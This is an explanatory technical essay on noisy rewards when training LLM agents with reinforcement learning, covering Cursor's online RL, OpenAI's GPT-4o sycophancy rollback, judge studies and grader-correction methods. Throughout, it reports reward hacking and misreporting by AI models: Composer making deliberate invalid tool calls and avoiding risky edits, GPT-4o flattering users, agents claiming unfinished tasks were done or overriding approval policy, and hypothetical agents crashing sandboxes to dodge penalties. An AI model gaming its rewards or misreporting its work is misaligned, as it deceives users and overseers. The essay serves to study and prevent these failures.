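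Some users judge responses more harshly than others do. If their harshness doesn't depend on the response, it averages out over many updates, but it still makes individual updates more erratic. GRPO removes such effects by comparing several rollouts on the same task, but a live request usually gets only one rollout. If users are harsher on some responses than on others of equal quality, the effect doesn't average out, and the policy learns to produce the kinds of responses they judge leniently.

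### Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab

The first model Cursor trained on live user behaviour was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab is closer to autocomplete than to an agent, since it makes one prediction at a time and the user accepts or ignores it within moments. It handles over 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

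$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

Even random errors can change what a model learns from this reward. Suppose users accept 10% of unwanted suggestions by reflex. A suggestion that the user wants with probability p then has a 0.1 + 0.9p chance of acceptance, which exceeds 25% once p is above about 17%. The model therefore learns to interrupt people more often than the designer intended, and more training doesn't correct this. A constant false-positive rate cancels out under GRPO, but it doesn't here because mistaken acceptances raise the reward only when the model shows a suggestion.

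After training, Tab interrupted programmers less, making 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The figures don't measure how many of the accepted suggestions were useful.

### How Cursor retrains Composer every five hours

Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, mainly in simulated coding environments, but a simulation can copy a computer much more faithfully than it can copy the person giving the instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, describe how Cursor also trains it on real use:

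1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust the model's weights and applies the change.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on its evaluation suites to check for significant regressions. One of these is CursorBench, which according to Epoch AI consists of ambiguous tasks, spanning several files, from real Cursor sessions.
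5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users, and the next cycle begins.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. The reward from each interaction depends on the difficulty of the request and the user's mood as well as the quality of the response, and the effects of difficulty and mood even out only over many interactions.

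Frequent releases matter because the data should be *on-policy*, meaning it comes from the same model that the update will change. The formula for the average update holds only for on-policy data. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain released Tab checkpoints every 1.5 to 2 hours for this reason.

Training on data from an old checkpoint can also push a behaviour too far. Suppose an agent asks too few questions, and users respond well when it does ask. Training makes questions more common until users find them annoying. The old data would still favour more questions, because it contains no reactions to an agent that asks too many.

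Cursor reports three results for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The share of agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. In the post, Cursor doesn't give confidence intervals or sample sizes, or specify whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

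Such small effects take a lot of data to confirm. If 10% of conversations had contained a dissatisfied message and the 3.13% was a relative drop, the rate would have fallen to 9.69%. A 95% confidence interval for the difference would exclude zero only with roughly 70,000 conversations per version. Cursor may well have had that many. But some of the drop in complaints could come from faster answers, since people who wait less may complain less about the same work.

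### How Composer avoided penalties

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One was to make invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained such calls, so Composer began to make them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never earned a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered this. They fixed it by keeping the invalid calls in the training data as negative examples.

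Composer probably learned to make broken calls because ordinary attempts at hard tasks mostly earned negative rewards, which made those attempts less likely. Examples with broken calls were discarded, so they were neither reinforced nor penalised, and their share grew as ordinary attempts declined.

The same problem could arise when training in sandboxes. Du and colleagues excluded rollouts with infrastructure failures so that the agent wouldn't receive zeros it didn't deserve. That is sensible as long as the agent can't cause the failures. If it can make a sandbox time out, it could learn to get bad rollouts excluded, which is the same escape that Composer found.

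In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the editing rate.

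Tab's reward has a similar structure, since showing nothing earns zero and a bad suggestion earns a negative reward. Its designers wanted the model to show nothing when it was unsure. But a coding agent that avoids every difficult edit is much less useful, because the user asked for those edits.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes in detail.

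OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory, and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

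A helpful signal can lead training to reinforce flattery if it is given too much weight. Suppose, hypothetically, that the primary signal lowers the score of a flattering answer by 0.3 and users' ratings raise it by 0.5. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.14 (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). If they make up 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.02 (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3), and training starts to reinforce flattery.

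OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report a training run that left out only the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

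The A/B test was a weak check on the reward because the two shared a source of error. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures. If people rate flattering responses higher, those ratings will reinforce flattery in training and then make the more flattering model look better in the test.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

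OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. In the fuller account, OpenAI also committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

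GPT-4o in ChatGPT was mainly a chat assistant, but an agent can please its user in a similar way, for example by saying that a repair is complete and well tested when it has checked very little.

### Are exploits harder to sustain with real users?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so they notice when the model fails, and each attempted exploit serves as a kind of bug report.

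Cursor's examples give the argument limited support. Its staff caught the excessive clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, and the post mentions no user complaints about them. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both exploits arose because it didn't.

The GPT-4o case is mixed evidence for the claim. User feedback helped OpenAI recognize the problem within days of the full release, but users' ratings had probably helped cause it, and users in the A/B test had liked the model.

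Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how much an agent's learning depends on how users' reactions are interpreted. A shopping agent built on the 600-million-parameter Qwen3-0.6B attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online store. A simulated user reacted to each attempt in words. Every night, Kongsilp fine-tuned the agent on the attempts that a judge had accepted. This method differs from GRPO but raises the same question of which attempts to reinforce. The agent initially scored about 13 out of 100 on 50 held-out tasks. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there.

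Kongsilp then used a separate language model to judge success from the user's reaction. Of five copies of the agent trained this way, two reached 55 and 57 after two weeks. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each had been trained on one to three attempts in which the agent bought nothing and the user thanked it warmly for trying, then left. The judge had counted the thanks as a sign of success, so the agents learned not to buy anything. Buying nothing could only lead to more failures that polite users would excuse, and at least 96% of the attempts these three copies learned from were failures.

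An improved judge first decided whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. With the improved judge, four of five copies scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth dropped to zero after learning from a single misread give-up. By day 60, the other four had also declined, to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of lessons, since the ones they had were mostly correct.

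Even if a judge interprets users' reactions correctly, it can't learn from them what the users don't know. Kongsilp also trained agents on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tasks, in which the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. The judge interpreted the reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

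Kongsilp designed the shopping user, including its politeness. The models were also very small and learned from few examples, so one mistake had far more influence than it would in Cursor's large batches. But large batches wouldn't remove an error that favours the same behaviour every time. Cursor's claim is therefore most plausible for failures that users can see and that cause them trouble. A programmer will find out that an agent cheated its way past a project's tests when the program breaks, but may keep code with a security hole for months.

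### Turning replies into verdicts and hints

Cursor hasn't published its full reward function, but *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open system in detail. The system trains an agent on what follows each of its actions, either the user's reply or the result of a tool call.

A judge scores each action based on what followed, voting +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for unclear. The system can collect several votes and use the majority. Because each live request gets only one response, there is no group of responses to compare it with, so the vote serves as the advantage.

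The judge's instructions contain several of the assumptions in the table above. The judge counts it as a success when the user says thanks or moves on, or when a tool call returns a result without an error, even though the agent may have called the wrong tool. It counts a request for a change as a failure, even if the user has only just thought of the change. Majority voting can reduce the judge's random mistakes, but not the mistakes that come from its instructions, because every vote follows the same ones.

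A reply can also explain what was wrong. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a short written hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and measures how likely the same model now is to produce each word of its earlier response. Training raises the probability of words that the hint makes more likely and lowers the probability of those it makes less likely. The update therefore carries information about individual words, while a vote gives one number for the whole response. When a reply contains no useful correction, the system uses only the vote.

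Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated rather than live users on OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer. The language model Qwen3-32B played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher working with school mathematics problems. The student wanted answers without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI writing. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted friendly phrases. The researchers counted how many sessions a 4-billion-parameter model needed before its first response satisfied the user three times in a row.

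| Method | Sessions, one model for all three users | Sessions, a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes and leaves the weights unchanged | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Each figure is an average over five trials. Combining votes with hints worked better than either alone, but when each user had a separate model, the combination was no faster than keeping notes. The preferences were also stylistic ones that a simulated user could apply the same way every time. The test shows that an agent can quickly adopt a consistent preference from conversation, but it can't show what happens when users are hasty, polite or mistaken about the result.

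Wang and colleagues also trained agents without users, to operate computers and call tools. They added the votes on individual steps to an ordinary outcome reward. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 for the tool-calling agent and from 0.31 to 0.33 for the agent that operates a graphical interface, though the graphical-interface agent was scored on tasks used in training. That agent was trained with three votes per step, and the others with one.

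*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a related method that gives the model the user's follow-up message instead of a written hint. The method then reinforces the words in the earlier response that the message makes more likely.

Real messages may be harder to learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled feedback in just over 100 real chat conversations and found that positive feedback was rare. When they tested GPT-4o-mini, it identified 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out did contain feedback. They also found that people sometimes praised a model for complying with an inappropriate request, so rewarding praise could weaken a model's safeguards.

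Liu and colleagues then used complaints to improve answers. A stronger model wrote two new answers, one after seeing the user's complaint and one from the original request alone. On one set of conversations, an automatic scorer that could see the complaint preferred the answer based on it only 48% of the time. Training on answers that used the complaints helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The study covers chat rather than agents, but an agent that learns from follow-up messages must also find the feedback before it can use it.

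### Should a deployed agent keep learning?

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that a deployed agent should keep learning if it still receives a reward after release and no fixed policy available to it would be optimal. They give four reasons why a policy that worked well at release can become outdated. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when recommendations alter people's tastes. The world also changes for other reasons, and the designers' goals may shift. Finally, the agent will meet situations that its training didn't include.

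Their examples include Cursor Tab and an algorithm that the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed in 2021. It matched drivers with passengers and kept learning from the outcomes. Lyft credited it with more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. Before releasing it everywhere, Lyft compared it with the old policy by repeatedly switching between the two in live use. The algorithm wasn't a language model, and a completed ride is a much clearer outcome than a polite reply.

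Behdin and colleagues also consider the objection that developers already adapt their models by retraining them periodically. They reply that humans then decide when and how to update, and that performance can decline between updates. Another objection is that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed policy can become unsafe as conditions change, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. That answer is less convincing for an agent that can develop an exploit between two checks. Frequent updates also leave less time to examine each version before release.

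They acknowledge that the reward may be sparse, delayed or missing, and limit their position to cases where developers can trust the reward. But they treat acceptance rates and click-through rates as reliable feedback. Developers can count acceptances and clicks accurately, but GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings were also easy to count and still favoured the wrong behaviour.

Sparse feedback slows learning even when it is correct. In an experiment with an earlier version of Kongsilp's judge, each copy of the agent received at most seven lessons in two weeks, compared with about 250 when the judge had access to the true outcomes.

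Delayed feedback is a problem for fast release cycles. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually receives a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a bug appeared a week later, more than 30 five-hour cycles would have passed, and the data would no longer come from the current model. They expect future agents to work for hours before returning to the user, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished result.

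Users also choose whether to give feedback, which can bias the ratings. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 2% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones rate the agent. It gets 16 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, an approval rate of 62%. If the share of dissatisfied users who leave a rating then falls to 1%, the approval rate rises to 89%, although the agent is no better. A policy that makes dissatisfied users give up without rating it would raise its approval rate in the same way, and collecting more ratings wouldn't reveal the problem.

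## Methods that make the training reward more accurate

Developers can improve a training reward by removing bad data, changing what the grader examines, adding a second grader, or adjusting the training update after scoring. They can also assign credit more precisely to the parts of a long rollout that earned it, without changing the scores. Researchers have tested data cleaning, changes to what the grader examines, and more precise credit assignment on agents. The evidence on second graders and adjusted updates comes mostly from mathematics problems and short programs, so it may not apply to agents.

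### Masking rollouts that the infrastructure ruined

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using about 13,000 sandbox images spread over several machines. Hardware and storage faults sometimes kept a sandbox from starting. The training software *masked* the affected rollouts, meaning it left them out of both the rewards and the update.

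Counting a crashed rollout as a failure distorts the advantages of the other rollouts for the same task, which changes the update even if the agent wrote nothing in the crashed rollout. Song and colleagues ran four rollouts per task and set each rollout's advantage to its own score minus the average of the other three. Suppose two rollouts succeed, one fails and one sandbox never starts. If the crash counts as a zero, each success gets +0.67 and the real failure gets −0.67. If the crash is masked, so that it is left out of the averages, each success gets +0.5 and the failure gets −1.

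Masking wastes only the computing time already spent on the lost rollouts. Its benefit is harder to determine because it was one of several measures in the reinforcement learning stage, which raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4%.

Early in training, about 20% of rollouts ran out of time, turns or tokens before submitting a repair, and they scored zero. When Song and colleagues graded the unfinished work, 24.3% of it solved the problem, so about 5% of all rollouts (0.20 × 0.243) were working repairs that scored zero. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. The software now submits whatever is in the repository when the budget runs out. A repair submitted this way earns 0.5 instead of 1 if it passes, so the agent still has a reason to finish on time.

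### When masking gives the agent a way out

Masking is safe only if the agent's behaviour doesn't affect which rollouts get lost. Suppose an agent repairs 25% of faults and starts running jobs that use too much memory. This habit crashes half of the rollouts that would have failed and none that would have succeeded. Out of 100 such rollouts, on average 25 succeed, 37.5 fail and 37.5 are dropped from training. The success rate among the remaining rollouts is 40%, compared with 25% without the habit, so training reinforces the habit even though it doesn't help the agent repair faults.

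Composer's deliberate invalid tool calls worked in the same way. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another system for training coding agents, blocks this particular exploit by giving every message with an invalid tool call an advantage of −5, whatever the result of the rollout.

Timeouts are harder to handle because either the server or the agent can cause them. Du and colleagues exclude them from LEGO-RL's training, which avoids penalizing the agent for slow servers but could reward stalling. Song and colleagues keep them in at half credit, which prevents this but penalizes some agents for slow servers. They mask only server and sandbox failures, most of which the agent is unlikely to cause. A developer can also track the masked share of rollouts for each task. If it rises during training while the infrastructure stays the same, the agent is probably causing some of the failures.

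### Rerunning tests to find the flaky ones

A *flaky* test gives different results on the same code. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) screened their training tasks by running the tests on each task's reference patch three times. Each run used a separate sandbox, a different random seed and a different test order. They kept a task only if all three runs gave identical results. This removed 6.8% of the tasks (166 of 2,438) in SWE-Gym, a public collection of repository problems, and 9.4% of those in SWE-rebench, a similar collection. Most of the flaky SWE-Gym tests depended on the order in which Python lists the items of a set, on random hash values, or on the computer's time zone.

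Running a test suite three times misses many flaky tests. A suite that randomly fails a working repair 10% of the time gives the same result in all three runs 73% of the time. Catching 95% of such suites would take 29 runs. Identical results also don't prove that a suite is correct. It might reject the reference patch every time, so developers need to check separately that the reference patch passes.

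The screen takes three test runs per task and uses no language model. It probably helps only modestly with suites that fail at random. A suite that wrongly fails 10% of working repairs has a J of 0.9, so by the 1/J² rule it needs about 1.23 times as many rollouts as an error-free suite for equally precise updates.

Test results can also change because something outside the sandbox has changed. Li and colleagues therefore froze the versions of all packages a task might install, and recorded the responses from outside websites so that later runs would receive the same ones. For a long training run, these steps matter more than the rerun, because running a test three times in one afternoon can't show that a package will change next month.

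### Checking the records instead of the agent's report

An agent can say that it has finished a task when it hasn't, or finish a task that it should have refused. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, Microsoft, 2026) gives an example of each. One agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field in the booking stayed empty. In another task, a traveller wanted to exchange a suite for a cheaper room, which under company policy required a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room anyway, refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller that everything was done.

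ThinkingBox is a sandbox for such business tasks. After each attempt, a grader separate from everyone in the conversation checks the records the agent has left behind and gives a pass or a fail. According to the benchmark's paper, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the simulated customer sees only the text of the conversation, not the records or the checks. It has no tools and can't change anything in the environment, so it can't leak the right answer to the agent or repair the agent's mistakes. In the version for training, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the checks and credentials stay hidden from the agent, and infrastructure failures never count as failed tasks.

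Kundu and Milletari used these checks as the reward and trained Qwen3.8-27B for 50 steps on tasks outside the benchmark. The number of benchmark tasks that the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, out of 507, so the trained model still failed at least once on almost four fifths of the tasks. This measure is demanding because a model needs a success rate of 96.6% on a task to have an even chance of passing it 20 times in a row.

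This comparison is between a trained and an untrained model, so it shows that reinforcement learning with state checks works, but not how well training with a different grader would have worked. The hotel example is also ambiguous, because the trained model left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts, but an agent that did nothing would have done the same. The rise from 38 to 107 tasks is better evidence, unless many of those tasks also call for leaving the records alone.

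State checks deal well with the false positives that undermined Kongsilp's agents, where polite customers thanked an agent that had failed. But they miss errors that leave no trace in the records. An agent might reveal another guest's details in the chat, give a false reason for a refusal, or skip a confirmation, as in τ-bench's water-bottle task. Checking only the final state can also miss a mistake that the agent later undoes. If the agent charges a card twice and then refunds the second payment, the balance is right, but the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime.

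### Giving rejected answers a second look

TinyV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, reviews only the mathematics answers that a rule-based grader has rejected, which limits the computation needed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by TinyV's developers in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based grader had rejected were correct.

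If the two graders err independently, their combined false-negative rate is the product of their individual rates, and their combined false-positive rate is nearly the sum. Suppose the rules reject 30% of correct answers and never accept a wrong one, while the reviewer rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The combined false-negative rate is 6% and the combined false-positive rate is 5%, which raises J from 0.70 for the rules alone to 0.89.

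On a task that the model solves only 5% of the time, however, the combined grader passes about as many wrong answers as right ones, whereas the rules alone pass only right ones. The policy can also learn to exploit the reviewer, because any answer that the reviewer wrongly accepts now earns a reward, even if the rules would have rejected it.

Cai and colleagues compared the arrangements by training four small models. The table gives the average pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

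| Model | Untrained | Rules only | Rules, with rejections reviewed | Judge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 29.6 |

Reviewing the rejections helped one model slightly and hurt the other three by 1.5 to 1.8 points. Using the judge for every answer was worse than using the rules alone for all four models, and it left Llama worse than before training. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but false positives from the judge would produce this pattern. These results are a reason to be cautious about the equivalent for coding agents, which would be letting a judge overrule a failed test suite.

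### Why a panel has fewer votes than members

Asking a judge several times, or asking several judges, reduces only the errors that they don't share. Suppose each judge's verdict has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c. The variance of the average over n judges is then

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the variance never falls below cσ².

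| Number of judges | Variance left if c = 0 | If c = 0.2 | If c = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 63% |
| 9 | 11% | 29% | 50% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% | 44% |

A panel of n judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of c is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than 2.3. Using nine judges instead of one therefore costs nine times as much but only halves the variance of the error. The errors in repeated votes from one judge are usually even more correlated.

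Repeated judging can still be worthwhile. Song and colleagues use it to choose among finished repairs, which is a different task from rewarding rollouts in training. A model predicts the test report three times for each of eight candidate repairs, and the software submits the repair with the best average. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 61.4% to 70.8%, while always choosing the best candidate would have given 76.2%. Song and colleagues report the predictor's accuracy as 77.59% in their text but 71.64% in a table.

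The voting rule matters as well as the number of judges. If three independent judges each have false-positive and false-negative rates of 10%, and the agent solves a task 5% of the time, majority voting lowers both error rates to 2.8%, but 35% of the rewarded rollouts are still failures. If all three judges must agree before a rollout earns a reward, the false-negative rate rises to 27%, but only 2.5% of the rewarded rollouts are failures. J is lower under the unanimous rule (0.73 compared with 0.94), but on such a hard task GRPO still gives successes a slightly larger advantage over failures than it does under majority voting. Correlated errors weaken both rules, and they do more harm in training than in evaluation because the policy can learn to produce outputs that fool all the judges.

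### Correcting the update for known error rates

A developer who knows a grader's error rates can try to undo their effect. As before, a is the false-positive rate, b is the false-negative rate, and random errors turn an intended reward y into an average recorded reward of a + Jy. The *backward correction* of Cai and colleagues reverses this formula:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{J}$$

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7. A recorded success becomes 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29, and a recorded failure becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A genuine success receives 1.29 in 80% of cases and −0.14 in the other 20%, which averages to 1. A genuine failure averages to 0. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, though individual rewards may be wrong.

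GRPO cancels this correction completely. Subtracting the group's mean removes the a, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the J. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use the same corrected reward in two ways. One version is based on Dr. GRPO, which has no division. The other divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that accurate scores would have had, the square root of

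$$Z = \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,b(1-b) + (1-\bar r)\,a(1-a)}{J^2}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average corrected reward, and the fraction is the variance that grading errors add. For an agent with a 25% success rate and a grader with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.478, of which 0.291 comes from grading errors. The remaining 0.1875 is the variance that accurate scores would have (0.25 × 0.75). An estimate of this variance from a group of eight can be far off, or even negative, so the software sets a minimum for it.

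The *forward correction*, also from Cai and colleagues, needs only the false-negative rate, b. It replaces the advantage with b for a recorded success and b − 1 for a recorded failure. With the same rates as before, these values are +0.2 and −0.8, so the average is 0 for genuine successes and −0.7, or −J, for genuine failures. Making failures less likely raises the probability of success because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. Unlike the backward correction, this method does not divide by J, so it avoids the instability that the division causes when J is small.

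These corrections do less than their names suggest. Random errors already leave the average update pointing in the right direction, so the direction needs no correction. In the Dr. GRPO version, the correction multiplies every advantage A by 1/J. If β is the strength of the KL penalty, then

$$\frac{A}{J} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{J}\big(A - J\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

The corrected run is therefore equivalent to an uncorrected run with a weaker KL penalty and a higher learning rate. This can be useful because a fixed penalty holds the policy closer to where it started when the grader is noisy. But a developer could get the same effect by tuning those two settings, without estimating any error rates. The version that uses Z also changes how much weight each task receives.

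The forward correction adds the same constant, b − 1, to every score. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this has no effect on the average update, but they argue that it still matters in practice because batches are small and GRPO caps its updates.

### Estimating the rates, and the gains with real graders

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of the rejected answers to TinyV. Suppose the rules accept 100 answers in a batch and reject 156, and a quarter of the rejected answers, 39, go to TinyV. If TinyV judges six of them correct, the estimated number of wrongly rejected answers is 6 / 0.25 = 24, and the false-negative rate is 24 / 124, or 19%. A moving average smooths the estimate and lets it follow changes in the policy. The method assumes that the rules never accept a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right.

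With the forward correction and this estimate, the four models in the table above reached 33.7%, 53.2%, 17.3% and 43.1%, which is 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the rules alone. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama were slightly less likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts than they were with the rules alone. The corrected runs also left out GRPO's normalization by group, which the other runs used, and this difference may account for part of the gain.

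El Mansouri and colleagues estimate both rates once, before training. They set aside 20% of the problems, about 1,500 for the mathematics set GSM8K, and spoil half of the correct answers by changing numbers or, for programs, adding bugs. Then they count the grader's mistakes. With 747 correct and 747 spoiled answers, the estimate of J should be within about 0.11 of its true value. However, an altered number may be easier or harder to spot than a policy's own mistakes, and the estimate doesn't change as the policy improves.

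They trained two small models with three existing reward models as graders, using the Dr. GRPO version:

| Task and grader | Grader's J | Qwen3-0.6B: without and with correction | Llama-3.2-1B: without and with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% → 74.9% | 64.0% → 68.5% |
| Mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% → 73.2% | 52.5% → 59.2% |
| Programs, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% → 10.5% | 8.6% → 8.7% |

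The scores rose in all six comparisons, by between 0.1 and 6.7 points, but the smaller gains may be due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried ordinary GRPO with the corrected reward but without the variance correction. GRPO cancels the reward correction, so this run should have been equivalent to the uncorrected one, yet its score with the first mathematics grader was 3.7 points lower. They attribute the drop to the missing variance correction, but a difference between two equivalent methods is more likely to be variation between runs. If so, developers need more repetitions before they can rely on gains of two or three points.

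A second result supports the same conclusion. When El Mansouri and colleagues flipped accurate scores at random, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% when trained on accurate scores. They suggest that the correction also acts as a kind of regularization. But the correction can at best recover the average update that accurate scores would have given, so the extra 5.3 points must come from the remaining randomness or from luck.

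### Errors that the corrections can't remove

Each correction treats all recorded successes alike, so an exploit that earns a 1 gets the same corrected reward as a genuine success, and a higher one than an honest failure. The backward correction can make this worse because it divides by J, which falls as an exploit spreads. If its estimate of J is kept up to date, the correction multiplies the exploit's advantage by a growing factor, which reaches ten at J = 0.1.

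Cai and colleagues describe the remaining bias as a covariance. If w is the weight that a rollout receives and G is the change in the model that would make the rollout more likely, then among rollouts with the same true outcome

$$E[wG] = E[w]\,E[G] + \mathrm{Cov}(w, G)$$

The corrections assume that the covariance is zero. It isn't zero if the grader favors wrong answers that begin with a certain phrase, because the higher-weighted rollouts then share features that the update can reinforce. In such cases, Cai and colleagues recommend combining their corrections with a stronger grader.

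They did test one kind of non-random error. The grader passed 20% of wrong answers, and it failed 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in certain other formats. Training on the uncorrected scores lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This is a large improvement, but only the false-negative rate varied with format, and a policy can avoid those errors by changing its format. The model had no trigger that would get wrong answers passed more often, so the experiment can't show that the corrections would have helped against something like the "python" trigger.

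### Hardening the grader and auditing its rewards

If a policy can exploit the grader, the developer has to repair the grader. Developers usually collect wrong answers that fooled it, then add them to its training data or write instructions that tell it to reject them. For instance, Cai and colleagues cite false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for answers that open with a promise to solve the problem step by step. A grader trained on such examples may learn to ignore the phrase, but this training doesn't protect against phrases that nobody has found yet.

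With Kongsilp's improved judge, more copies of the shopping agent were still working after two weeks, but a single misread reply was enough to ruin a copy.

Blocking specific exploits also tends to leave gaps. Song and colleagues disabled two Git commands, *git log* and *git show*, to stop the agent from looking up the fix in the project's history, but other Git commands can read the same history while it remains in the sandbox. LEGO-RL removes the history while the agent works, which is safer because it doesn't depend on a list of forbidden commands.

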